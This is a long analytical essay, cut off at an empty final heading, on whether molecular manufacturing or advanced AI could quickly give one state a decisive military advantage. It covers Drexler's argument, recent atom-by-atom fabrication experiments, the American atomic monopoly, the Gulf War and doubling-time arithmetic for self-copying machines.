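# Whether new technologies can yield rapid decisive military advantage, and the risk from weapons designed before they can be built

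## The argument that a manufacturing breakthrough could bring sudden military power

A decisive military advantage is enough superiority to defeat or disarm every rival, including nuclear-armed ones, with losses the holder accepts. States ordinarily take years or decades to build up armed strength because weapons need designs, tests, factories and trained workers, and rivals can usually see enough of this to respond. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that a new kind of manufacturing could remove most of the delay. He imagined programmable machines that would build objects out of atoms, including more machines like themselves. He concluded that the first state to get them could create a decisive force with unprecedented speed, because the machines would multiply fast and the weapon designs would already be finished.

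Popular retellings made the book famous for a different danger, "gray goo", in which swarms of tiny robots multiply out of control and consume the world. The military argument concerns deliberate use by a government and does not depend on anyone losing control of a machine. Writers on automated factories and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now make much the same argument.

### Assemblers and replicators

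An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would build objects by placing atoms or small groups of atoms under program control. It would hold one reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press until a bond forms, a process chemists call mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, chemists mix reactants, usually in a liquid, and random thermal motion brings the molecules together. Drexler later used the term "molecular manufacturing" for large-scale production by mechanosynthesis.

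Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, which is a molecular machine, reads a genetic instruction and links amino acids into a protein in the order it specifies. Given a different instruction, the same ribosome makes a different protein. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, compared the proposed assemblers to engineered ribosomes that would join many kinds of building blocks in two or three dimensions, whereas natural ribosomes make only chains.

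A replicator is a machine or system of machines that can make a complete copy of itself. A ribosome on its own is not a replicator, but the whole cell is. A bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 different proteins and several strands of RNA. Other ribosomes make the proteins, and separate machinery copies the RNA from DNA.

The same distinction applies to artificial machines. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, points out that an assembler need not be able to make everything, and that a factory need not reproduce itself, just as semiconductor plants do not make semiconductor plants. In 1986 Drexler pictured microscopic assemblers that copy themselves. By the twentieth-anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he thought such devices needlessly complex and preferred "nanofactories", which are desktop-sized or larger and have molecular machinery fixed in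 place inside. This change matters less to the military argument than it might seem, because a nanofactory that can build another nanofactory is still a replicator.

Such a factory would be a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy and improves many other technologies. Today's production machines are specialised for tasks such as shaping plastic or cutting metal. Drexler compares the factory to the computer, which replaced the typewriter, the calculator, the record player and much else because all of their work could be done by arranging bits. Physical goods are arrangements of atoms, so a machine that could arrange atoms freely would have similarly broad uses. But *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's caveat that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Some structures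 are unstable, and others have no workable sequence of assembly steps.

### The argument of 1986

Drexler made the military case in chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction". The chapter covers both assemblers and thinking machines, which, in a line that Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, quotes, "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Laid out as steps, the argument runs:

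1. Replicators multiply quickly, so one working machine can soon become a very large stock of machines.
2. Replicating assemblers can make almost anything, weapons included. The weapons need not be new in kind, since a state could start with improved copies of the ones it already has, in stronger and lighter materials.
3. Engineers can work out designs in detail before the machines exist (Drexler's term is design-ahead), and production of those designs can begin as soon as the machines work.
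4. The first state to succeed could therefore rapidly gain a decisive military force.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. Fast replication alone is not enough, since yeast multiplies quickly but produces mostly more yeast. A state with a superb design but no fast way to produce it would have only a prototype. If a state had a billion assemblers but no designs for them to build, it would have to start an ordinary weapons programme, with the usual delays, while its rivals worked on their own assemblers. Drexler added this combination to older worries about secret weapons. It shortens the time between the breakthrough, when the first general-purpose machine works, and the finished arsenal.

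Drexler's reasons for expecting speed were partly physical. Small parts move shorter distances, so they can cycle faster. In the 2003 exchange of letters that Baum introduced, Drexler wrote that making the moving parts a million times smaller would raise both their operating frequency and the factory's output per kilogram a million times. In 2006 he estimated that a 10-kilogram nanofactory could make 10 kilograms of products "in hours or less", with raw materials as the main cost. By that estimate, a nanofactory able to build another like itself could do so in hours or less.

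Drexler made the same claim for advanced AI because a machine able to do engineering could design weapons and speed up the development of other technologies. Whoever had it first would therefore advance faster in every field. Such a machine would supply the designs that the third premise requires, but would not by itself supply the factories to build them.

He thought the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. In 2003 he told his chief critic that a country which neglected molecular manufacturing while its rivals pursued it would in effect be choosing "unilateral disarmament". A government that believes this argument has a reason to try to develop the technology before its rivals do.

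### The dispute over feasibility

That critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to release what they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in those molecules would not need to be held separately because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley then objected that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make steel, titanium or a silicon crystal. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning would do the solvent's job of bringing the right molecules together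 and keeping the wrong ones apart, and that engineers could choose other conditions where one set gave the wrong product. In his closing letter, Smalley wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will get a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list".

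Much of this argument depended on facts that hardly anyone had measured. The National Research Council, reviewing the field at the request of Congress, saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at atomic dimensions but "a vast gulf" between the slow experiments of the time and mass production. It calculated that if the smallest features in large-scale manufacturing kept halving every five years or so, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years, in the mid-2040s. Molecular manufacturing of large objects would also require very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. Proponents had published arguments that all of these are attainable. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reproduces the review's conclusion that the reliability of such systems is very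 difficult to predict and that the experiments to support a prediction did not appear to exist. Drexler, a co-founder of that institute, welcomed the review as a milestone, though it called for evidence and did not endorse the proponents' claims.

### Atomically precise fabrication in 2025 and 2026

No general-purpose assembler exists, and Ventura's retrospective of December 2026 still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal. But researchers have now done some of the missing experiments. The most relevant come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. The company's authors include Ralph Merkle, whose computational work Drexler cited against Smalley.

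The company's method adapts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny current that leaks across the gap. Researchers have used such microscopes to move single atoms for more than thirty years, but they seldom know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so they do not know exactly what they are pressing against the surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the roles of probe and sample. Their probe ends in a flat, clean patch of silicon crystal, and tall molecules standing on the sample opposite act as the tips. The team uses each molecule to image the patch, and the molecule can then react with it. To remove a hydrogen atom from the patch, the team strips an iodine cap from a molecule to expose a reactive end and lines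 that end up with the chosen atom. They then set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) deeper at each attempt, until the hydrogen transfers to the molecule. This worked in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues) reported building carbon structures by placing two-carbon units at chosen sites on silicon at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero. The largest pattern was an X of nine units, or 18 carbon atoms. The researchers also bonded a second unit onto one already in place to make a four-carbon chain. Success rates ranged from 84% to 97%, depending on the step.

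Those rates are good for chemistry of this kind but poor for manufacturing. At 93% per step, a sequence of 100 steps has roughly one chance in a thousand of finishing without a mistake, and a useful machine would take vastly more steps than that. Correcting errors along the way would improve the odds. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports a first small example, in which the team picked a stray silicon atom off the surface to restore the intended pattern.

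The same paper bears on Smalley's objection. On bare silicon, the team's standard tool deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often tore out a silicon atom instead, which is close to what Smalley predicted. The team then redesigned the tool, as Drexler had said engineers would, mainly by swapping one germanium atom for carbon. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 recorded attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. Dry, mechanically guided chemistry in a vacuum can therefore work with high reliability, and the strong form of Smalley's case has failed. But the list of reactions is still short: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a pair of carbon atoms. The longest sequence of removals in the paper is about ten atoms, and the paper describes the technique as a prerequisite for "eventual" products. All of these results come from one company,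 which keeps the underlying data as intellectual property.

Current methods are also much slower than the nanofactories Drexler describes. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had an AI system control a microscope to push molecules into a honeycomb pattern on copper. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), arranging 37 molecules took about 900 iterations over 25 hours, at roughly a minute for each manipulation, and a person occasionally had to repair the microscope's tip. Drexler assumes that each device in a nanofactory would perform about a million operations a second, which is about 60 million times faster, and that enormous numbers of devices would work in parallel.

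More optimistic forecasts usually concern something broader. In August 2026 the Nanjing University physicist Song Fengqi said that a wave of industrial development in atomic-scale manufacturing could come within ten years (Gao 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). His examples were low-damage chip processing, single-layer materials and the rapid creation of new molecules. None of these is an assembler or copies itself.

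### The same argument without assemblers

The form of Drexler's argument applies to any technology that can copy itself, make a wide range of things and start from finished designs. Software can be copied faster than any assembler could copy itself, and at almost no cost, but it needs machinery to make anything physical. Automated factories that could build more automated factories would grow much more slowly than nanofactories, but they could start with the parts and materials industry uses now. The argument's premises can therefore be tested against cases much closer to present technology than molecular manufacturing is.

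This also means that the chemical feasibility of assemblers does not determine whether a state could gain a sudden military advantage. A state might gain one through automated industry even if assemblers prove impractical. Even if assemblers work as Drexler hoped, the advantage might never come, because the new weapons might fail on first use, a rival might catch up within months, or enough of an enemy's nuclear missiles might survive to deter an attack. Drexler's conclusion depends on these further conditions as much as on his stated premises.

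| Claim | Section that examines it |
|---|---|
| The first state's force would be decisive | What counts as a decisive military advantage |
| Replicators multiply quickly | How fast a self-copying technology becomes abundant |
| Engineers can design the weapons before the machines exist | What it means to design a weapon before it can be built |
| The designs work when someone first builds them | Whether untested designs work the first time |
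| The first state stays ahead for long enough | How long a technological lead lasts and what it is worth |
| The new force could defeat nuclear-armed rivals | Whether a new arsenal could overcome nuclear deterrence |
| Designs held in reserve change how rival states behave | How unbuilt arsenals affect stability between states |
| Designing ahead alters the odds of disaster | How designing ahead changes estimates of catastrophe |

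## What counts as a decisive military advantage

Drexler concluded that the first state with assemblers could create a decisive force. How plausible that is depends on what "decisive" means. It could mean that a state can defeat most of its neighbours, which several states could already do, or that it can disarm the United States, Russia and China together without losing a city of its own, which no state has ever been able to do. There are many degrees of superiority between these two, and writers on the subject often use similar words for different degrees.

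### Military dominance and world domination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz says he thinks advocates of an American race to advanced AI mean the same thing by "robust military superiority". But Bostrom's concept is broader than military advantage, because an actor might also gain control through wealth or persuasion, and domination includes governing the losers afterwards.

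Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a narrower idea in *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues against a race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They start from the assumption that motivates such a race, that ASI would give its first developer a decisive military advantage over states without it. For this to be true, they argue, ASI would have to both produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

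Katzke and Futerman require a rapid leap because advantage is relative. If capability rises gradually, rivals have time to start their own projects and stay roughly level, or to attack the leader's project before it succeeds. They accept that a state might gain a decisive lead slowly, but think it unlikely, since the losing states would see it coming and the technology would probably spread across borders. Speed, however, only explains how a state might get the advantage, so it doesn't belong in the definition. A state that took thirty years to become able to disarm every rival could still disarm them. The nuclear condition does belong, because a rival that can still destroy the attacker's cities has not been defeated in any useful sense.

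*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides military advantages at the same point, into "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. The paper's examples of weapons that might provide it include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's critical infrastructure in a single attack. A strategic monopoly would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. That would take something able to defeat nuclear arsenals, such as a means of finding every hidden missile submarine. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Katzke and Futerman's standard. Subnuclear dominance is much easier to imagine, but a state that had it still could not force a nuclear-armed rival to give up anything the rival thought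 worth a nuclear war.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the power a state might have if it alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors' power over the Aztecs. Readers had already debated that example in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014). One participant called the Spanish conquests a case of decisive strategic advantage because a few hundred men had twice taken large empires. Others replied that the Spanish had also captured their opponents' leaders, recruited many local rebels and brought diseases to which the population had no immunity. The conquests are therefore weak evidence about what better weapons can do by themselves.

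### Four things to ask of any advantage

Whether a military advantage is decisive depends on who the opponent is, how long the advantage lasts, what the holder would lose by using it, and whether the holder would use it. People often conflate these questions.

A decisive military advantage requires the ability to defeat or disarm any rival, but not the ability to govern the defeated country. Complete battlefield superiority over one opponent is not enough, because a state may lack it against another. Katzke and Futerman extend the requirement to all plausible coalitions, since states facing a common threat may combine. Superiority in battle may not bring control, even over a weaker opponent. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures by a country that was more powerful than its opponents by every measure. In Iraq, however, the 2003 invasion did remove the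 government, and the trouble came in controlling what followed.

A technical lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the holder to build the new weapons in quantity and finish using them. A country may have the best submarines or aircraft for years without ever being able to disarm anyone with them. The lead need not be permanent, although a state that disarmed its rivals and then withdrew would give them a chance to rearm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the holder might prevent this by stopping all other AI programmes, through threats or war, and so making its position permanent. Its military advantage would then be close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

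Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the losses the winner would suffer. Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China, but observe that it would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. By that standard, it has no decisive advantage over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays did much to popularise the idea of an AI race, describes an advantage that would meet this standard. In passages that Amadori and colleagues collect, he predicts that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own, even if the rival had a nuclear deterrent.

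Holders differ in how much loss they will accept. An arsenal that would be decisive for a government prepared to lose ten cities may be useless to one that is not prepared to lose any. Mateusz also counts "moral costs", meaning harm to other people that the holder is unwilling to inflict. He gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where a few dozen or a few hundred people with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact. Industrial countries have not imposed their will there despite an enormous technological gap, though Mateusz concedes that they also have little to gain by trying. The example mainly shows that states sometimes decline to use overwhelming force they have.

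A state's willingness to attack is therefore better judged separately from the losses it would suffer. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, doubted that democratic leaders would attack a large nuclear arsenal even if they had advanced nanotechnology. He thought that, without an immediate provocation, they would probably be unwilling to fight even a non-nuclear war against a large power that had already lost its nuclear weapons. He may well be right, but governments and their fears change, so a rival that has to plan for the worst will look at what the state with the advantage could do.

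Economic predominance is also distinct from decisive military advantage, though it contributes to military power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to change the basis of wealth, because automated workers would turn capital into labour and the number of advanced chips a country has could determine its output. But turning wealth into weapons takes years, and a very rich country can remain vulnerable to a poor one with a few dozen nuclear missiles.

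A state could defeat the world's armed forces without outproducing the whole world. In the discussion that KatjaGrace led, one participant disputed the suggestion that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He wrote that outweighing the relevant armies might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave such a team smaller than the world's militaries. Those figures are for a private project, and a large state would start much closer to the size of the world's militaries.

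### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For a little over four years, only the United States had this entirely new kind of weapon. No other episode in modern history comes as close to the situation Drexler described. Katzke and Futerman use nuclear weapons as their example of a single development that shifts the balance of power immediately and dramatically.

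The stockpile figures do not fit "immediately" very well. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists two weapons for 1945 and 13 for 1947. Gartner's reference table in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for every year, including three times as many weapons for 1945. The official count is probably more reliable, since the department and its predecessors built the weapons, but the arsenal was very small until 1948 on either count.

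| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Combined yield, kilotons of TNT (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |

The average yield stayed at 20 to 25 kilotons per weapon, so almost all of the growth came from making more bombs.

The bombs were also hard to deliver. At first only specially modified B-29s, known as Silverplate bombers, could carry an atomic bomb, and there were 65 in all, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How B-29 Crews Trained to Drop the Bomb*. The B-29 and its successor, the B-50, could not reach Soviet targets from the continental United States, so war plans relied on bases in places such as Britain and Okinawa. Both aircraft were also too slow to avoid jet interceptors, according to Weapons and Warfare's *B-29 and B-36*.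 In addition, the bombs had to be assembled by specialist teams. Weapons and Warfare reports elsewhere that by January 1949 Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, had more than 120 suitable aircraft but only six assembly teams, with a seventh in training.

American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise as many as 245 divisions and send 120 into Western Europe. American planners thought it impractical to defend Western Europe against such an attack, and several of their plans had the Allies falling back as far as the Pyrenees while bombers struck the Soviet Union from abroad.

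The American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked six officers, two from each service, to study what the bombing would achieve. They reported in May 1949, three months before the American nuclear monopoly ended. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) examined a plan to strike 70 urban areas in about 30 days. They estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently, and kill as many as 2.7 million people. They expected that it would not by itself bring about surrender or critically weaken the leadership's hold on the country, and that for most Soviet citizens it would confirm official propaganda and strengthen the will to fight. Soviet forces would still be able to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran short.

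These estimates assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target. The officers had instructions to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study, so their figures for physical damage are closer to a best case than a forecast. Their view of Soviet morale was much less certain, and the Joint Chiefs' draft covering memorandum called it informed opinion on a subject that did not allow firm evaluation.

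### Why the monopoly did not prevent a Soviet bomb

Some prominent people wanted the United States to attack while it could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of its design. He expected war to become inevitable once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal, and he favoured attacking first.

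The American government tried diplomacy instead, and in 1946 it proposed a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it. Being the only country with the bomb did not give the United States enough leverage to get even this agreement.

A threat to bomb the Soviet Union unless it gave up its atomic programme would have faced several difficulties. In 1947 the official stockpile would have covered fewer than a fifth of the 70 areas in the later plan. Soviet forces could have answered any attack by occupying Western Europe, the region American policy most sought to protect. The bombing plan was also not designed to stop the Soviet bomb. The committee's annexes on industrial targets cover petroleum, steel, chemicals and rubber, aircraft, machine tools, electric power and railways, but not the atomic programme. Some American planners did not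 expect the Soviet Union to have atomic weapons in quantity for eight to fifteen years, so they had less reason to hurry than von Neumann believed.

### Was the monopoly decisive?

One reading of these years is that the American advantage was never decisive. The Harmon report strongly supports this view. It concluded that a month of atomic bombing, even with perfect delivery, would have left the Soviet government in power and its army still able to advance. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book added that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. The participant thought that losing a few more cities would probably have led it to overrun the rest of Europe.

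The other reading is that the advantage was decisive and the United States chose not to use it. This is more plausible than the committee's bleakest findings suggest, because the United States might well have won a long war. The committee assessed only the first phase of a longer campaign, and the United States was making more bombs every year: 43 in 1948, 123 in 1949 and 264 in 1950, according to the Department of Energy. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to reply with. Harmon and colleagues thought that Soviet military capability would shrink progressively after the first advances, and they called the advantages of early use "transcending" from the standpoint of national security.

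The two readings disagree partly about what losses the United States could have accepted in order to win. Winning would probably have meant seeing Western Europe overrun, fighting to retake it, and killing millions of Soviet civilians. If the United States would not have accepted the loss of Western Europe, its advantage was not decisive even in 1949. Calling the advantage decisive requires believing that the United States could have borne that loss and merely preferred not to. The second reading is hard to defend for the years up to 1947, whatever losses one thinks were acceptable, because the United States had too few bombs.

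Reluctance also played a part, and later events show that it can persist when the numbers are far more favourable. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Although it had 22,229 nuclear weapons in 1961 and China had none, it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The possibility of a Soviet response complicated the decision, so reluctance alone does not explain it.

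The timing of the American build-up bears more directly on Drexler's argument. The stockpile reached a militarily serious size only in the last year or so of the monopoly, and it passed a thousand weapons in 1953, four years after the monopoly ended. The United States had a working design in 1945 but could not produce weapons quickly. Drexler expected self-copying machines to remove that delay, so the atomic monopoly does not refute him. But it does show that a country can gain surprisingly little from being the only one with a revolutionary weapon while the weapon is scarce.

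### The 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War is the usual example of what a state with plenty of superior technology can do. In early 1991, after weeks of bombing, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about four days of ground fighting and lost very few soldiers. Its forces had precision-guided weapons, night vision, satellite reconnaissance and stealth aircraft. Many American officials concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" had taken place and could guarantee quick victories with few casualties.

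Gubrud objected that the war had been a "turkey shoot". Iraq was outnumbered, its equipment was a generation behind, and it had few resources and no allies. Its defeat did not show how the same American forces would fare against an opponent of roughly equal strength. He thought the enthusiasm reflected a common mistake, which is to imagine that one's own future weapons will work without problems while the enemy neither takes simple countermeasures nor catches up. An article from NDU Press (2020), the publisher of the US National Defense University, similarly notes that American leaders turned to precision weapons in the 1980s to defeat the massed forces of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but nobody ever found out whether the weapons could do so.

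The objection is sound against the Pentagon's conclusions. The coalition had both better technology and greater numbers, so it is impossible even to tell from the war how much the technology contributed on its own. But the objection does less damage to Drexler's argument. He claimed that a manufacturing breakthrough could quickly leave former equals as far behind as Iraq was in 1991, or further, not that better weapons would defeat an opponent that remained an equal. If that happened, the Gulf War would be a fair guide to the fighting between conventional forces.

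Victory over Iraq would still be a poor guide to a war with Russia or China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he hopes AI superiority might bring about an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand. The comparison has the same problem, because in 1991 the United States had no conventional equal but Moscow still controlled thousands of nuclear warheads. In the terms of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the American advantage was at most subnuclear dominance.

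### A working definition

A decisive military advantage is the ability to defeat or disarm any likely coalition of rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, with losses the holder accepts. Those losses include damage to allies it means to protect. The advantage must last until the rivals are defeated or disarmed. It falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it does not require the ability to govern the defeated countries. It also does not require any intention to attack. A government could have a decisive military advantage for several years, never use it, and lose it when a rival caught up.

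## How fast a self-copying technology becomes abundant

The plants that made the first American atomic bombs could not copy themselves, so output grew only as fast as people could build more plants. Self-copying machines would remove that limit. A factory that makes one machine a day has made ten after ten days. If one machine copies itself once a day and every copy does the same, there are more than a thousand machines after ten days and more than a million after twenty.

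### The arithmetic of doubling

The length of such growth depends on the starting stock, the target and the doubling time, which is the time in which a stock of self-copying machines doubles:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting stock)

The base-2 logarithm counts how many times the starting stock has to double to reach the target.

Suppose a state has one kilogram of self-copying machinery and wants 10 million tonnes, about the weight of a hundred large aircraft carriers. That is a ten-billion-fold increase, or about 33 doublings. If each doubling takes 1,000 seconds, the whole process takes about nine hours. If each takes a day, it takes about a month, and if each takes a year, it takes about 33 years.

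The time needed to reach a target depends much more on the doubling time than on the target's size. Building ten times as much machinery takes only 3.3 more doublings, whereas a doubling time ten times as long makes the whole process take ten times as long. Most of the growth comes at the end. After 23 of the 33 doublings, the stock weighs about 8,400 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the target, so a rival might see little cause for alarm until late.

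A state that already has suitable machinery can skip the early doublings:

| Starting stock | Doublings to reach 10 million tonnes | At 1,000 seconds each | At one day each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 33 | 9 hours | 33 days | 33 years |
| 1,000 tonnes | 13 | 3.7 hours | 13 days | 13 years |
| 1 million tonnes | 3.3 | 55 minutes | 3.3 days | 3.3 years |

Starting with a million tonnes of existing machinery saves about 30 years for a slow technology and about eight hours for the fastest one. Only machinery that can take part in the copying counts toward this head start. The first assembler would begin near the top of the table, since nothing in today's factories could do its work, while automated factories might begin near the bottom.

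### Drexler's 1,000-second replicator

The figure of 1,000 seconds comes from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces. Drexler began with the speed of a single operation, noting that some fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. He reasoned that an assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so a million movements a second would be "sluggish" for it, like a person moving an arm about once a minute.

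He then estimated the size of the machine. One arm with its supporting box would contain about a million atoms. A replicator would need several arms, a device to read instructions from a molecular tape, chemical processors and a simple computer, which would add about 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. A machine that places a million atoms a second would place a billion in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions.

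Ten hours contain 36 such periods. One replicator working alone would make 36 copies in that time, but if every copy also makes copies, the stock doubles 36 times and exceeds 68 billion. Together, these machines would weigh about a milligram if they consisted mostly of carbon. They would reach a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, which agrees with Drexler's figure of less than a day. They would reach ten million tonnes about six and a half hours later.

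Drexler's margin for error covers the number of atoms but not the speed of placing them, and the experimental evidence on speed is so far very discouraging. The Oak Ridge researchers reached a rate of about one manipulation a minute, at which placing a billion atoms would take 1,900 years. He also assumed that every operation succeeds and that every replicator always has the right chemicals within reach.

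But the conclusion can still hold if Drexler was a thousand times too optimistic. A replicator would then copy itself in about twelve days, and one kilogram would grow to 10 million tonnes in just over a year. For assemblers to multiply quickly, they would need to copy themselves in days or weeks and have a supply of everything the copies consume.

### Feedstock, energy and heat

Growth at Drexler's rate cannot go on for long. About 20 hours after the replicators weighed a ton, they would outweigh the Earth. The military argument depends on whether the state would have its arsenal before shortages stopped the growth.

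Half of the 10 million tonnes appears in the last doubling. With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, the machines would have to take in 5,000 tonnes of raw material every second during that doubling. The world's iron mines produce about 80 tonnes of ore a second, based on the annual total in Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). With a one-day doubling time, the machines would need 58 tonnes a second, which is still most of what those mines produce. With a one-year doubling time, they would need about 160 kilograms a second, which an ordinary mining company could supply.

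Energy gives a similar result. However good the technology, making a kilogram of most materials from the Earth's crust and atmosphere takes at least a few megajoules, and often a few tens. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the last 1,000-second doubling would draw 50 terawatts, nearly three times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. If the last doubling took a day instead, it would draw about 0.6 terawatts, and if it took a year, less than two gigawatts, which one or two large power stations could provide.

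Drexler's replicators float in a bottle of chemicals that supply both materials and energy. The chemical industry already makes tens of millions of tonnes a year of each of its most common products, so a government could stockpile a very large supply of feedstock before it had a working assembler, although a stockpile that big would be hard to hide. The replicators could then multiply extremely fast until the stockpile ran out.

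After that the machines would have to collect their own energy, which takes longer. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy running on such panels cannot double in less than about a week, even if nothing else it does takes time or energy.

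Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder, a physicist and researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, worked out how far engineers could shorten this time if they cared only about fast growth. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes solar cells inside a thin plastic film, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. The film lasts one year instead of 25, and batteries made largely from iron ore store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once Binder includes the factories that make the system and the delays in supplying them, the shortest doubling time for energy production is between about ten days and a month, depending on the design.

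This limit would still apply to nanotechnology if it also had to store power overnight and send it over long distances. If it could do everything locally, Binder cannot rule out doubling times of several days. Some algae double in a couple of hours, but they do not generate electricity or move energy across a country.

Waste heat would also slow the machines. Energy spent beyond the chemical minimum turns into heat, and the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum. Equally wasteful replicators that doubled every 1,000 seconds would give off about 10 kilowatts per kilogram, as much as several electric kettles. A thin layer of machines might shed that much heat, but a large solid block could not, because heat escapes only through the surface. The heat might also help people find replicators that had escaped control.

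### Special conditions and missing parts

An assembler that works only in a near-perfect vacuum, or close to absolute zero, is only part of a replicator, because the pumps, chambers and refrigerators have to be copied too. If those take a month to make, the whole system takes at least a month to double. CBN's experiments used these conditions. A practical nanofactory would have to either seal its own working space and build the seals and pumps as part of each copy, or use chemistry that works in ordinary surroundings.

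A small dependence on outside parts can matter even more. Suppose the machines can make 99 percent of their own weight but have to import the rest, perhaps as computer chips, and outside industry can supply 10,000 tonnes of those parts a year. The stock of machines can then grow by at most a million tonnes a year, however quickly they copy the other 99 percent. Growth stops being exponential, and reaching 10 million tonnes takes ten years. A government could stockpile the parts, as it could feedstock, but it would then have to do some of the work before the breakthrough.

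These limits rule out Drexler's rate for millions of tonnes of machinery but still allow very fast growth. If replicators used stockpiled chemicals to double every 1,000 seconds until they weighed 1,000 tonnes in total, and then doubled every ten days, they would reach 10 million tonnes in about four and a half months. Most governments take longer than that to order a new warship. The replicators would be drawing about five gigawatts by the end of even the fast phase, so this isn't a cautious estimate, but it is consistent with the energy limits above.

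### Three stages of an industrial explosion

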